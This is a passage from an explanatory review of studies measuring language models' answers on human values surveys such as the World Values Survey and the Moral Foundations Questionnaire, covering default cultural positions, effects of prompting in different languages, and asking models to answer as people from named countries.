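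Comparing a model with whole countries makes it look extreme, for the same reason as on the cultural map. Comparing it with groups of similar individuals is fairer. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five such groups. The centre of the most unusual group, which contained 10.5% of respondents, was 0.69 from the human average. GPT-4o (0.95) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.51) were farther from the average than that, while Claude Opus 4.6 (0.61) and one of Tencent's small Hunyuan models (0.41) were closer. Many models, but not all, are therefore unusual even by the standard of individual people.

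The study's ranking of the values is less convincing than its distances. Stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement, came first for nine of the twelve closed models, whereas models given Schwartz's own questionnaire tend to favour self-direction, universalism and benevolence. The WVS has few questions about excitement. In the paper's later experiments, stimulation scores change only in steps of one eighth, which suggests that they depend on just one or two questions. If so, a single unusual answer could put stimulation at the top of a model's ranking.

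### What "an average human being" asks for

A model told to answer as an average human being could treat the instruction as a formality and give its own views, or take it literally and estimate what people in general think. The researchers score the answers the same way in both cases, but a position beside Finland on the cultural map would reflect the model's own views in the first case and its estimate of people's views in the second.

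On the literal reading, GPT-4o's position is a mistake about the world. Average human answers would have put the model at (0.38, −0.01), far from Finland. That target is slightly imprecise because some questions don't allow an average answer. The question about trusting people, for example, offers only trust or caution, and a model that chose the most common answer to each question would land somewhat away from the average. But this doesn't explain a rating of 10 out of 10 for homosexuality, because the world average is far below 10.

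If GPT-4o is giving its own default answers, its position on the map is not a mistake, because a respondent does not have to agree with most people. GPT-4o then simply tends, when it has to choose, to give tolerant and fairly secular answers like those common in Finland. It may give some of those answers because it is a program. A model that truthfully reported having no religion and no country would score closer to the secular-rational end without holding any view about religion or nations.

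The ten wordings offer a partial test of whether the models took the words literally. Some ask for "an average" or "a typical" person, and others only for "a person" or "an individual". If they did, the first kind should produce answers closer to the world average. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect of particular wordings, which suggests that the GPT models largely ignored the word "average". But the same result would appear if a model's estimate of the average person's answers already matched its own.

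Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might describe themselves, each starting with "I am". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in Western countries do, while people in many other societies more often mention family ties and social roles. This is some evidence that GPT mistakenly represents the average person as Western, since the question was plainly about other people.

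Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have taken the instruction more literally, since it landed close to the average country. Its rating of homosexuality under 25 of 29 other wordings also differed from the one it gave as "an average human being". The two readings can't explain all of those differences, because eight of the 29 wordings also contained the word "average", and the rating must have differed under at least four of those eight.

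Researchers could separate the readings by asking each question twice, once about the model's own view and once about what most people in the world would say. The two answers can differ. In the experiments on reporting wrongdoing by friends and relatives, models chose to report far more often than they predicted a human would. If a model answered both versions as Finns do, anyone using it to simulate public opinion would need to correct its estimates of what most people think. A model that gave Finnish answers only for itself could still describe the rest of the world accurately when asked.

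## Asking in a different language

Most results so far come from questions in English, although people use chatbots in many languages. A model that learned Arabic mainly from text by Arabic speakers might also have picked up their values, and so might answer more like an Egyptian when asked in Arabic. Researchers have tested this idea in more than a dozen languages. They agree that changing the language changes a model's answers, but not on whether the answers move towards those of its speakers. The best evidence is that they do, but only slightly.

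### What a difference between languages can mean

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.06 out of 5 for loyalty on a moral foundations questionnaire in English and 2.46 in Spanish. The model may have learned to value loyalty less from Spanish text, but the gap could also arise because the Spanish translation differs slightly in meaning, because the model is worse at understanding Spanish, or because it gives lower ratings in Spanish whatever the question.

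Even official translations of a survey can change what a question asks. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, translated some WVS questions back into English. One asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. A person could reasonably give these three questions different ratings. Human respondents read the translations too, so it is fair to compare a model's German answers with those of Germans. But a difference between a model's German and Arabic answers may come from the wording of the questions alone.

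Weak language skills mattered more in early models. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) used the MFQ to compare multilingual models with people. According to Aksoy, those models had trouble with negation and longer sentences, especially outside English. If newer models were guessing in some languages, their repeated answers should vary more in those languages, but Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that language made hardly any difference to consistency in the ten models they tested. This doesn't rule out misunderstanding, since a model can misread a question the same way every time.

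A habit of choosing higher or lower numbers distorts scores most when agreeing with any statement in a questionnaire moves the score in the same direction. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, gave eight models the F-scale, a set of 30 statements from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes by how strongly people agree. Scores were higher in Mandarin than in English. Llama 4 Maverick rated its agreement that an insult to our honour should always be punished at 1.33 out of 6 in English and 3.00 in Mandarin. A model that agreed a little more with everything in Mandarin would also look more authoritarian. That can't explain every answer, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed slightly less in Mandarin (1.67, compared with 2.00 in English) that a country needs devoted leaders more than it needs laws.

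Missing answers can also distort the comparison, because a model's averages in two languages may come from different sets of questions. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn told models to answer as a human, without naming a country, GPT-4 produced a usable answer 91% of the time in English and 36% in Farsi. GPT-3.5 did so 100% of the time in Hindi and 38% in Russian.

### Moral foundations in eight languages

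Aksoy used the 36-item MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Four models answered it 100 times in each of eight languages, on a scale from 1 to 5. Aksoy then compared four languages counted as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese. The table shows how much higher each model scored in the Western languages.

| Foundation | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.1 8B |
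|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.84 | +0.45 |
| Equality | −0.48 | −0.08 | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| Proportionality | +0.04 | +0.92 | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Loyalty | +0.07 | +0.57 | +0.47 | +0.69 |
| Authority | −0.22 | +0.34 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
| Purity | −0.26 | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.19 |

(Aksoy's own comparison prints GPT-4o mini's two purity averages the wrong way round. The figure here follows from the scores for the separate languages.)

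Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 scored higher on every foundation in the Western languages, and GPT-3.5 did so on every foundation but equality. This looks more like a general tendency to choose higher numbers than a difference in values, since the higher scores include both equality and proportionality, and both care and authority. Differences between individual languages also suggest this. GPT-3.5's average over the whole questionnaire was 4.29 in Russian and 2.77 in Spanish. Its loyalty scores in those languages differed by 1.94 points, but subtracting each language's overall average, as researchers do when they centre scores on Schwartz's questionnaire, reduces the gap to 0.42.

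The instructions may have contributed to the differences between languages. Aksoy used official translations of the questionnaire but machine-translated the instructions and had native speakers check them. The instructions told the models never to use words such as "cannot" or "however", and not to write negative sentences about the subject. These rules could lead a model to avoid the answer "does not describe me at all", and it might follow them more strictly in one language than in another.

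Centring also reveals a difference in purity that isn't visible in the raw scores. In English, all four models scored purity 0.33 to 0.89 points below their own average for the questionnaire. In Arabic, two models scored it slightly above their average, and the other two scored it no more than 0.21 points below. In both GPT models, purity ranked fifth of the six foundations in English and second in Arabic, which a uniform shift in the ratings can't explain. The change is in the direction one would expect from Arabic text, since several purity items concern chastity and the sacredness of the body, but the translation could also be responsible.

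Aksoy compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages, leaving out Chinese and Farsi for lack of data. With the six languages combined, GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty and authority. The same was true of GPT-3.5 on loyalty and proportionality, and of Llama on care. Mistral NeMo differed from people on all six foundations.

These matches are less impressive because they combine the languages. A model can match the combined human average while scoring much too low in one language and much too high in another. GPT-3.5's loyalty scores averaged 3.56 across the six languages but ranged from 2.46 in Spanish to 4.40 in Russian. Aksoy concludes that the models adapt their moral judgments to each language instead of imposing English norms. The scores do show that answers differ between languages, but adapting to a culture would also mean answering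 more like its people. When Aksoy looked at the languages separately, the models were closest to people in English and deviated more in Arabic and Japanese.

### One question in Arabic and Chinese

The WVS asks how important religion is in a person's life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Egyptians and Chinese people give very different answers, so the question should show whether changing the language alone changes a model's answer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models the question in Arabic and in Chinese, telling them only to reply "from the perspective of a human". They also asked it in English, telling the models to reply as an Arab or a Chinese person.

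| Respondents | Arabic or Egypt | Chinese or China |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 1.03 | 3.25 |
| All models, asked in the language | 1.89 | 3.43 |
| All models, asked in English with a nationality | 1.08 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o, asked in the language | 1.11 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked in the language | 3.50 | 3.00 |

The human averages for the importance of religion are 2.22 points apart. Changing only the language moved the models 1.54 points in the right direction, about 70% of the human difference. GPT-4o overshot, rating religion as completely unimportant in Chinese. DeepSeek instead rated religion as less important in Arabic than in Chinese, the reverse of the human pattern. Naming a nationality in an English prompt reproduced the human difference almost exactly (2.21 points), so the models had information about both populations that changing the language did not fully elicit.

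Religion is an unusually favourable example because it was one of the three questions, along with casual sex and sex before marriage, on which the models' answers followed human differences most closely. On homosexuality and abortion, people's answers vary greatly between countries, but the models' answers hardly changed with the language. For homosexuality, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean) was 0.59 among people and 0.10 among models asked in different languages. For abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.07.

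### Whether answers move towards the right country

Studies of whole sets of WVS questions seem to contradict each other. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, find that changing the language effectively steers models towards a country's opinions. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn find that it does not overcome the models' bias towards the values of a few rich countries.

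Liu and colleagues put 144 questions to eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, in English and in eight other languages. They chose ten countries in which the WVS had used only one language, so that they knew which version people had read. They asked each model to state what percentage of answers would fall on each option, and compared these percentages with the survey's. For a question with *N* options,

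fit = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance that Czolgowski and Iyasele also used, measured in scale points. They averaged the fit over all the questions, so a perfect match scores 1. These are the averages for the eight models:

| What the prompt contained | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
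| Instruction to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| That instruction and five real distributions from the country | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Across all models, countries and types of prompt, using the local language improved the fit in over 82% of 240 comparisons, but the improvement was small. On a question with four options, raising the fit from 0.812 to 0.837 reduces the average error from 0.56 to 0.49 scale points. DeepSeek-R1's fit in English ranged from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States, so a gain of about 0.025 would close less than a quarter of that gap.

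The comparison also does not show whether asking in Chinese brings a model's answers closer to China's in particular. If the model spread its percentages more evenly over the options in Chinese, for example, its fit might improve for many countries. To rule this out, a researcher has to check how well the model's answers in Chinese fit other countries, and how well its answers in other languages fit China.

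Bulté and Rigouts Terryn made both checks. They paired each of 11 languages with one country and asked ten models to answer as a human, without saying where the human was from. For each language, they correlated the models' average answers with each country's, using the 23 WVS questions on which answers varied enough. The table shows six of the languages. The fourth column shows how well the paired country's answers matched the models' answers in the other ten languages.

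| Language | Paired country | Correlation with that country | Same country, other languages | Correlation with Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt | .26 | .13 | .69 |
| Hindi | India | .25 | .08 | .67 |
| Chinese | China | .38 | .27 | .81 |
| Russian | Russia | .23 | .33 | .76 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | .84 | .69 | .83 |
| English | United States | .82 | .72 | .81 |

Asking in a country's own language raised the correlation with that country by .08 on average across the 11 languages, but asking in Russian lowered the correlation with Russians. Some of the gains had little to do with the particular language. Questions in Hindi produced answers slightly closer to those of Chinese people (.42) than questions in Chinese did, and questions in Arabic produced answers closer to those of Indians (.28) than questions in Hindi did. The last column shows that the answers stayed close to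 those of Germans in every language.

The two sets of results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Both show a modest average gain from using a country's own language, but neither shows that this removes the skew towards rich countries. The models probably aren't the main reason for the different emphasis, since both teams tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Their questions differed more, because Bulté and Rigouts Terryn deliberately included moral questions on which countries disagree strongly.

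The measures also respond differently to a uniform shift in ratings. Suppose a model's ratings in English follow the same pattern as Chinese people's but are all half a point too high, and asking in Chinese lowers every rating by half a point. The Wasserstein measure that Liu and colleagues use would then show a nearly perfect fit, while a correlation would not change. If language mainly affects how high a model's ratings are, as much of Aksoy's data suggests, the Wasserstein measure can show gains that a correlation does not. Those gains may not reflect a better grasp of a country's values.

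Other research suggests that changing the language of the questions affects a model's answers without reliably bringing them closer to those of the language's speakers. Durmus and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring Claude closer to speakers of those languages. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with WVS respondents in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and concluded that a model skilled in a language does not necessarily represent its speakers' values well. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could express different ones in Chinese and English.

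### Separating the language from the country

A question in Japanese also indicates that the user is probably in Japan. To test whether the language has any effect beyond this hint, researchers vary the language and the named country separately. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), for example, uses English and simplified Chinese, each with an American cultural prompt, a Chinese one or none. If a model told to answer as a Chinese person gives the same answers in both languages, its answers depend on the named country rather than the language.

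Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that naming a nationality reproduced the differences between countries better than asking in the local language did. For each question, they tested whether the models' answers for the 11 countries differed in the same way as the answers of people there. The average correlation on the WVS questions was .23 with the local language alone, .38 with the local language and a nationality, and .44 with English and a nationality. On six cultural dimensions from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, the correlations were .10, .28 and .53. Language changed the answers about as much as a nationality did, but much of that change was unrelated to real differences between the countries, and it partly obscured the more accurate effect of the nationality.

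When the prompt already named a country, also using the local language made this measure worse. When the researchers compared each country's whole profile of answers, the local language was slightly better than English (.57 against .55). Liu and colleagues' table shows a clearer benefit from combining the country's name with the local language, possibly because they asked for percentages, which turns the task into estimating how a population answers. A newer study, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, supports the idea that this framing matters. It put 101 questions based on the WVS to four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), using 13 pairings of a language with a country. Adding the country to a question in the local language often changed the answers considerably, but not always towards the human ones. For three of the four models,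 asking how people in the country would answer worked better than telling the model to be one of them or telling it that the user came from there.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) audited advice instead of survey answers. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and challenging a manager. The prompts were in English or the language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models rated each piece of advice from 1 (putting the family or group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

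To compare the advice with local opinion, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a WVS question, converted the country's average answer to the 1-to-5 scale used to rate the advice, and subtracted it from the advice's rating. India's converted average for the dilemma about a woman's career after marriage was 2.08, so advice rated 3.9 would count as 1.82 points more individualist than Indian opinion. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than local opinion.

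These gaps are hard to trust. A rating of 3 for a paragraph of advice may not represent the same degree of individualism as a converted survey average of 3. The survey questions listed in the paper also don't match their labels. It lists obedience as question 31 of the survey's seventh wave, but the questions on qualities children should learn, including obedience, are 7 to 17. It lists question 75 for women's careers, but that question is about confidence in universities. The calculation may still be sound if these are only misprints. But if the audit used those questions, the gaps are weak evidence of whether the advice fits local views of family and marriage, and the surprising result for Japan may be an artefact.

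The comparison between languages avoids this problem because it compares two pieces of advice for the same country. With the country named in both prompts, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English. Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more, which was not statistically significant. The effects for Claude and Gemini are also weak evidence, because a standard correction for testing three models requires a p-value below about .0167, and theirs were .017 and .034 respectively. Once a user has said which country they come from, the language they write in seems to make little difference to how individualist the advice is, and the direction of the difference varies between models.

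## Asking the model to answer as someone from a named country

When an English prompt names a country, models on average answer much more like people there than they do by default, and the newest models come fairly close. But naming a country makes the match worse for some places, including several where the default answers were already close. The results also depend on whether the model is asked to play one citizen or to estimate how the whole population would answer.

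### GPT models on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models leaned towards self-expression by default. They then asked the models the same ten questions again for each of 107 countries and territories, this time beginning the instruction with, for example, "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". The table shows the average distance on the cultural map between a model's answers and the real country's position.

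| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

GPT-3 moved closer to more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining average distance of 1.57 is still large on a map where Finland and Jordan are about four units apart.

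That average also combines very different results for individual countries. Jordan was the farthest country from GPT-4o's default position, but the model matched it well when the prompt named it. Naming the country worsened the match most for the other five countries in the next table.

| Country | GPT-4o, no country named | GPT-4o, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
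| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with five open-weight models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, using the shorter instruction "You are a citizen of X." Naming a country had a consistent effect on these models too. They then used a program that tries many instructions and keeps those that bring the answers closest to the country's real position. Its instructions beat the handwritten one in most cases. Because the survey results guide the search, a closer fit is weaker evidence that the model had already learned how people in the country answer.

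### Why the nearest countries can lose the most

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o's default answers were already closer to some countries than to others. They were 0.20 from Finland, so naming Finland could improve the match by at most 0.20 but could worsen it by much more. Naming Jordan could improve the match by up to 4.10. If naming any country left the model with an error of exactly 1.57, the match would get worse for every country that started closer than that and better for every country that started farther away.

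GPT-4o's good default match with Finland was therefore not evidence that the model had much information about Finns. A model with no information about Finland would have matched it just as well by giving the same answers.

Naming Finland shifted GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.23 units (2.43 − 0.20), more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan, when an accurate picture of Finnish opinion would have required almost no movement. Arithmetic doesn't explain why the answers moved so far, but the model may have exaggerated whatever it associates with Finland, much as American volunteers did when they imitated conservatives.

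The answer format can also produce a caricature. Suppose that 60% of people in a country say that others deserve trust, compared with a quarter of people worldwide. A model playing a typical citizen at temperature 0 will answer "trust" every time. The worldwide standard deviation is 0.43, so the model's answer is (1 − 0.6) / 0.43 = 0.9 standard deviations beyond the country's real average. If it gives the majority answer to every question, these errors can add up. But the default answers were just as coarse and still fell close to Finland, so the format is unlikely to be the only cause. The distances don't show which way the answers moved, so both explanations remain untested.

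The arithmetic doesn't explain Taiwan's result either. Taiwan was 2.40 units from GPT-4o's default position, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the model's answers moved 1.54 units farther away when it was asked to answer as someone from Taiwan. Its picture of the country was probably wrong.

Newer models also have trouble with countries for which their answers need only a small adjustment. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* asked its questions in each country's language, so the prompts for Britain, the United States and Kenya were all in English. It measured how much closer a prompt brought a model's answers to the real ones, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Asking GPT-5.4 how someone from the country would answer brought it 0.073 closer on average across 13 pairings of language and country, but only 0.010 closer for Britain and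 0.025 for the United States. Qwen3-235B's answers moved further from the real ones for both countries. Kenya was among the countries with the largest gains, so prompting in English does not explain the poor results for Britain and the United States. The paper's explanation is that models reproduce large, well-known contrasts more easily than small differences between similar countries.

Naming a country can still bring a model's answers closer to that country's real scores when its default answers are already close. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to eight models and, for each of six countries, added up the models' distances from the country's real scores. The default answers were closest to the United States, and naming it reduced the total distance from 1,028 to 892. Naming France, which started farther away, raised the total from 1,310 to 1,489.

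### Newer models and two decades of surveys

The most thorough recent test is *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which compared four models with WVS results from 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. For each of the ten map questions, the researchers asked the models what share of a population would choose each option, rather than asking them to play a person. The prompt described the population as "a population of adults", as the people of a named country, or as the people of that country in a given year. The researchers repeated each request ten times and averaged the results.

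| Model | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Years behind the latest survey | Share of steady change captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 0.68 |

These errors are in different units from those of Tao and colleagues. Daryani and colleagues weighted every component of an axis equally and did not stretch the result to the map's customary scale, so nearly all countries fall within 0.7 of zero on each axis. An error of 0.20 on their map is half the average country's distance from the centre (0.40). GPT-4o was very close to Finland at that same distance on Tao and colleagues' map.

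Naming the country reduced the newer models' errors by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. Some of that difference is probably due to better models. The rest could come from asking for percentages instead of a single answer, or from using fewer countries.

The average distance of 0.40 is also a useful benchmark, because placing every country at the centre of the map would give roughly that error. When the prompt named no country, all four models had errors above 0.40. Their answers were not close to the world average, even though the prompt asked about a population and not about the model's own views. Naming the country brought the error well below 0.40 for all four.

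On the self-expression axis, the remaining errors are in the same direction as the models' default answers. Qwen placed countries 0.12 too far towards self-expression, GPT 0.09 and Claude 0.04, while Gemini did not show this bias. On the other axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT placed countries about 0.05 too far towards traditional values, and Qwen placed them 0.07 too far towards secular ones.

Errors varied more between countries than between models. Iran had the smallest average error (0.09) and Thailand the largest (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Most of these high-error countries have plenty of text online in their own languages, so a shortage of training data doesn't obviously explain their errors.

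Daryani and colleagues also checked which past survey each model's answer matched best when the prompt gave no year. On average it was between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one, which suggests that the models' information about countries is out of date. The measure exaggerates this, because an answer that doesn't match the latest survey can only match an older one. A model that matched one of a country's three or four surveys at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind on average. The models were between 0.67 and 0.97 behind, which is only somewhat better than chance. Naming the year of the latest survey might be expected to help if outdated information were the main problem, but it changed the average error by less than 0.01.

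The models did worse on change over time. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they captured between 45% and 68% of the movement. In the four countries that had barely changed, they showed movement that had not occurred. Six countries, including India and Japan, had turned back towards their earlier values. Across the four models and these six countries, only four of 24 attempts to reproduce the turn had both a sharp turn at the right time and at least half the real movement.

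Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values during this period, so a model could get the direction right by applying the same trend everywhere. To test for this, the researchers shuffled each model's estimated changes among the periods between surveys. If a model had captured when a country changed, its estimates should fit the survey record better in their true order. Gemini's estimates clearly did, and Claude's only just did. GPT's and Qwen's fitted about equally well either way, which suggests that these two models mostly captured the general trend and not the history of particular countries.

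### Moral foundations by country

Models do less well at estimating moral foundations, at least in the studies so far, which tested older models. The largest study is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They asked GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, and compared the estimates with 90,802 people's actual answers. The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, they tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

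*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes several checks on this result. The researchers weighted the human answers by age and sex to match each country's population, and they ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. They also surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in local languages and put the questions to the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. A different questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, gave similar results in 63 countries.

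In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail summarised the finding as models portraying non-Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". That claim goes somewhat further than the ratings support. If Nigerians give high ratings partly because they use the scale differently, a model that predicts lower ratings is wrong about their answers but not necessarily about how morally concerned they are. Differences in scale use are harder to accept as the reason models underestimated purity across most countries, because the same models overestimated care.

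The main survey was online, so its human respondents may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. A model that correctly described the whole population could therefore appear wrong, although it isn't clear in which direction.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, also used the MFQ-2 but had models answer as people from 19 countries instead of estimating an average. He tested a small and a large model from each of three families (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and collected 50 sets of answers from each model for each country. He concluded that the models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than others.

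His results only partly support this. For each of the 36 items, he tested whether a model's answers differed between countries by more than chance would produce. Mistral 7B showed no significant difference on 34 items, so naming a country hardly affected its answers. But Qwen 2.5 7B showed significant differences on all but two items, so its answers did vary by country, though the differences could still be in the wrong direction.

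The regional pattern in Münker's table also conflicts with his conclusion. Averaged over the six models, the gap between models and people was smaller for the five African countries (1.42) than for the five European ones (1.57). The difference widens (0.90 against 1.17) without Mistral 7B, whose answers were by far the furthest from people's. Ireland had a larger gap than any African country, and Japan had the largest of all (2.97). Münker describes the gaps as average absolute differences between ratings from 1 to 5, which can't exceed 4, yet one of them is 4.79. Until that is explained, it is safer to treat the gaps as a rough ranking than as distances.

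The evidence of weaker estimates for non-Western countries therefore comes mainly from the GPT study. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* that errors were especially bad for the Middle East, but on the cultural map, newer models placed Iran more accurately than any other country. Better models may explain some of this difference, and so may the questions. Religion features heavily in the cultural map, and in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, naming a country helped most on questions about religion. The models did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

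### Playing a citizen and estimating a population

Asking a model to "answer as someone from Egypt" is a different task from asking it "How would people in Egypt answer?" The second prompt has a correct answer, such as the percentage of Egyptians who chose each option. The first can have more than one acceptable answer, because a secular Egyptian is as much an Egyptian as a religious one. If 70% of a country's people agree with a statement, a model that represents them accurately should agree in about 70% of its attempts, so testing this requires asking it repeatedly.

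*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses separate prompts for the model's "default judgment", the values widely shared in a culture, and a single respondent with a given demographic profile. Tao and colleagues tell the model to be "an average human being" from a country, which falls between the last two because the model answers as one person, but that person is defined as a statistical average.

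Asking a model to answer as someone from a country can give different results from asking it to predict how someone from there would answer. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.031 closer to the real ones when it answered as someone from the country and 0.073 closer when it made a prediction. The figures were 0.059 and 0.075 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.020 and 0.034 for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.019 either way. Every prompt, including the prediction prompt, also told the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. This could have mixed the model's own answer into its predictions, so the advantage of asking for a prediction may be larger than these figures.

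The same experiment included a prompt that only said where the user came from, such as "I am from Kenya." The answers still moved by 0.15 to 0.17 on average, even though the prompt didn't ask the model to play or predict anyone. Qwen's moved slightly away from the real answers. A model's supposedly default answers can depend on what it has been told about the user.

Models that answer as one citizen at a time also tend to produce answers that vary less than those of the real population. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real WVS respondents from 12 countries, covering their age, sex, religion and general outlook, and asked for each person's answers to six questions. He then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means that both vary equally. GPT-4o scored 0.58 and Claude Opus 4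 scored 0.60.

Post-training seems to be largely responsible for the low disagreement. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a disagreement score of 1.22, which is too high, and the first stage of post-training reduced this to 0.59 with almost no gain in accuracy. Training a later version on other WVS questions made it the most accurate model in the study, with 57.9% of its answers correct, but its disagreement score fell to 0.50 and was only 0.11 for Nigeria.

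Some loss of variety is expected when a model always gives its most likely answer, because people who match the same description still disagree. But raising the temperature to 1 hardly changed the trained model's score (0.51), so the model was giving nearly all the probability to one answer on questions where real people differ. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because giving each country's most common answer for everyone in it would have scored 63.2%, higher than any of the models, despite simulating no disagreement within a country.

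### Knowing a country's values and holding them

When a model's answers match a country's after the prompt names it, the model has information about how people there answer, but that information may be quite shallow. The World Values Survey publishes its results and its map, and many texts describe Jordan as religious and Sweden as secular. A model could do well by applying such descriptions to each question. That would explain why the models in these studies were better at religion than at trust in institutions, and better at a country's position than at the timing of its changes. Researchers could test this with new survey questions whose results have not been published.

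A pollster in Helsinki may predict Jordanian answers very well without sharing Jordanian values. Similarly, GPT-4o's close match with Jordan doesn't show that it holds Jordanian values when asked to answer as someone from Jordan. Nor did its default position near Finland show that it understood Finns. A model with no values at all could produce both results.

A model that can give Finland's answers or Jordan's on request may still have values of its own, just as a pollster who can do the same has values. Tests that name a country don't show whether the model's default answers come from a preference, a belief about the average person or a habit learned from text, because the default answers appear only when no country is named.

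The errors that remain after naming a country may be more informative. If a model's own leanings influence its estimates of other people, its errors should be in the direction of its default answers, much as people often wrongly assume that others think as they do. Several results fit this prediction. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries too far towards self-expression. The GPT models in the moral foundations study overestimated care and underestimated purity, which resembles the default profile of many newer models.

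Other results don't fit a pull towards the default. Finland's answers were close to GPT-4o's default, so such a pull would have helped, but the model's estimate was more than two units away. According to Dolan, the GPT models also overestimated authority in Western countries, although models' default judgements of scenes of wrongdoing tended to be lenient about disobedience. Even if estimates did tilt consistently towards the default, the cause could be training text written mainly by educated internet users, which could distort both a model's default answers and its picture of everyone else. Comparing models trained on the same text but post-trained towards different default answers would help to separate these explanations. If their estimates of Jordan or Thailand shifted along with their defaults, the defaults would be influencing the estimates.

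## Political, occupational and fictional personas

A persona prompt can also give a model a job, a political label or an invented character. Such prompts usually change the model's answers in the expected direction, but the size of the change is often wrong when compared with human answers, especially for conservative personas. Most jobs and invented characters have no human answers to compare with, so those results show only what the model associates with the description.

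### Two measures of stability

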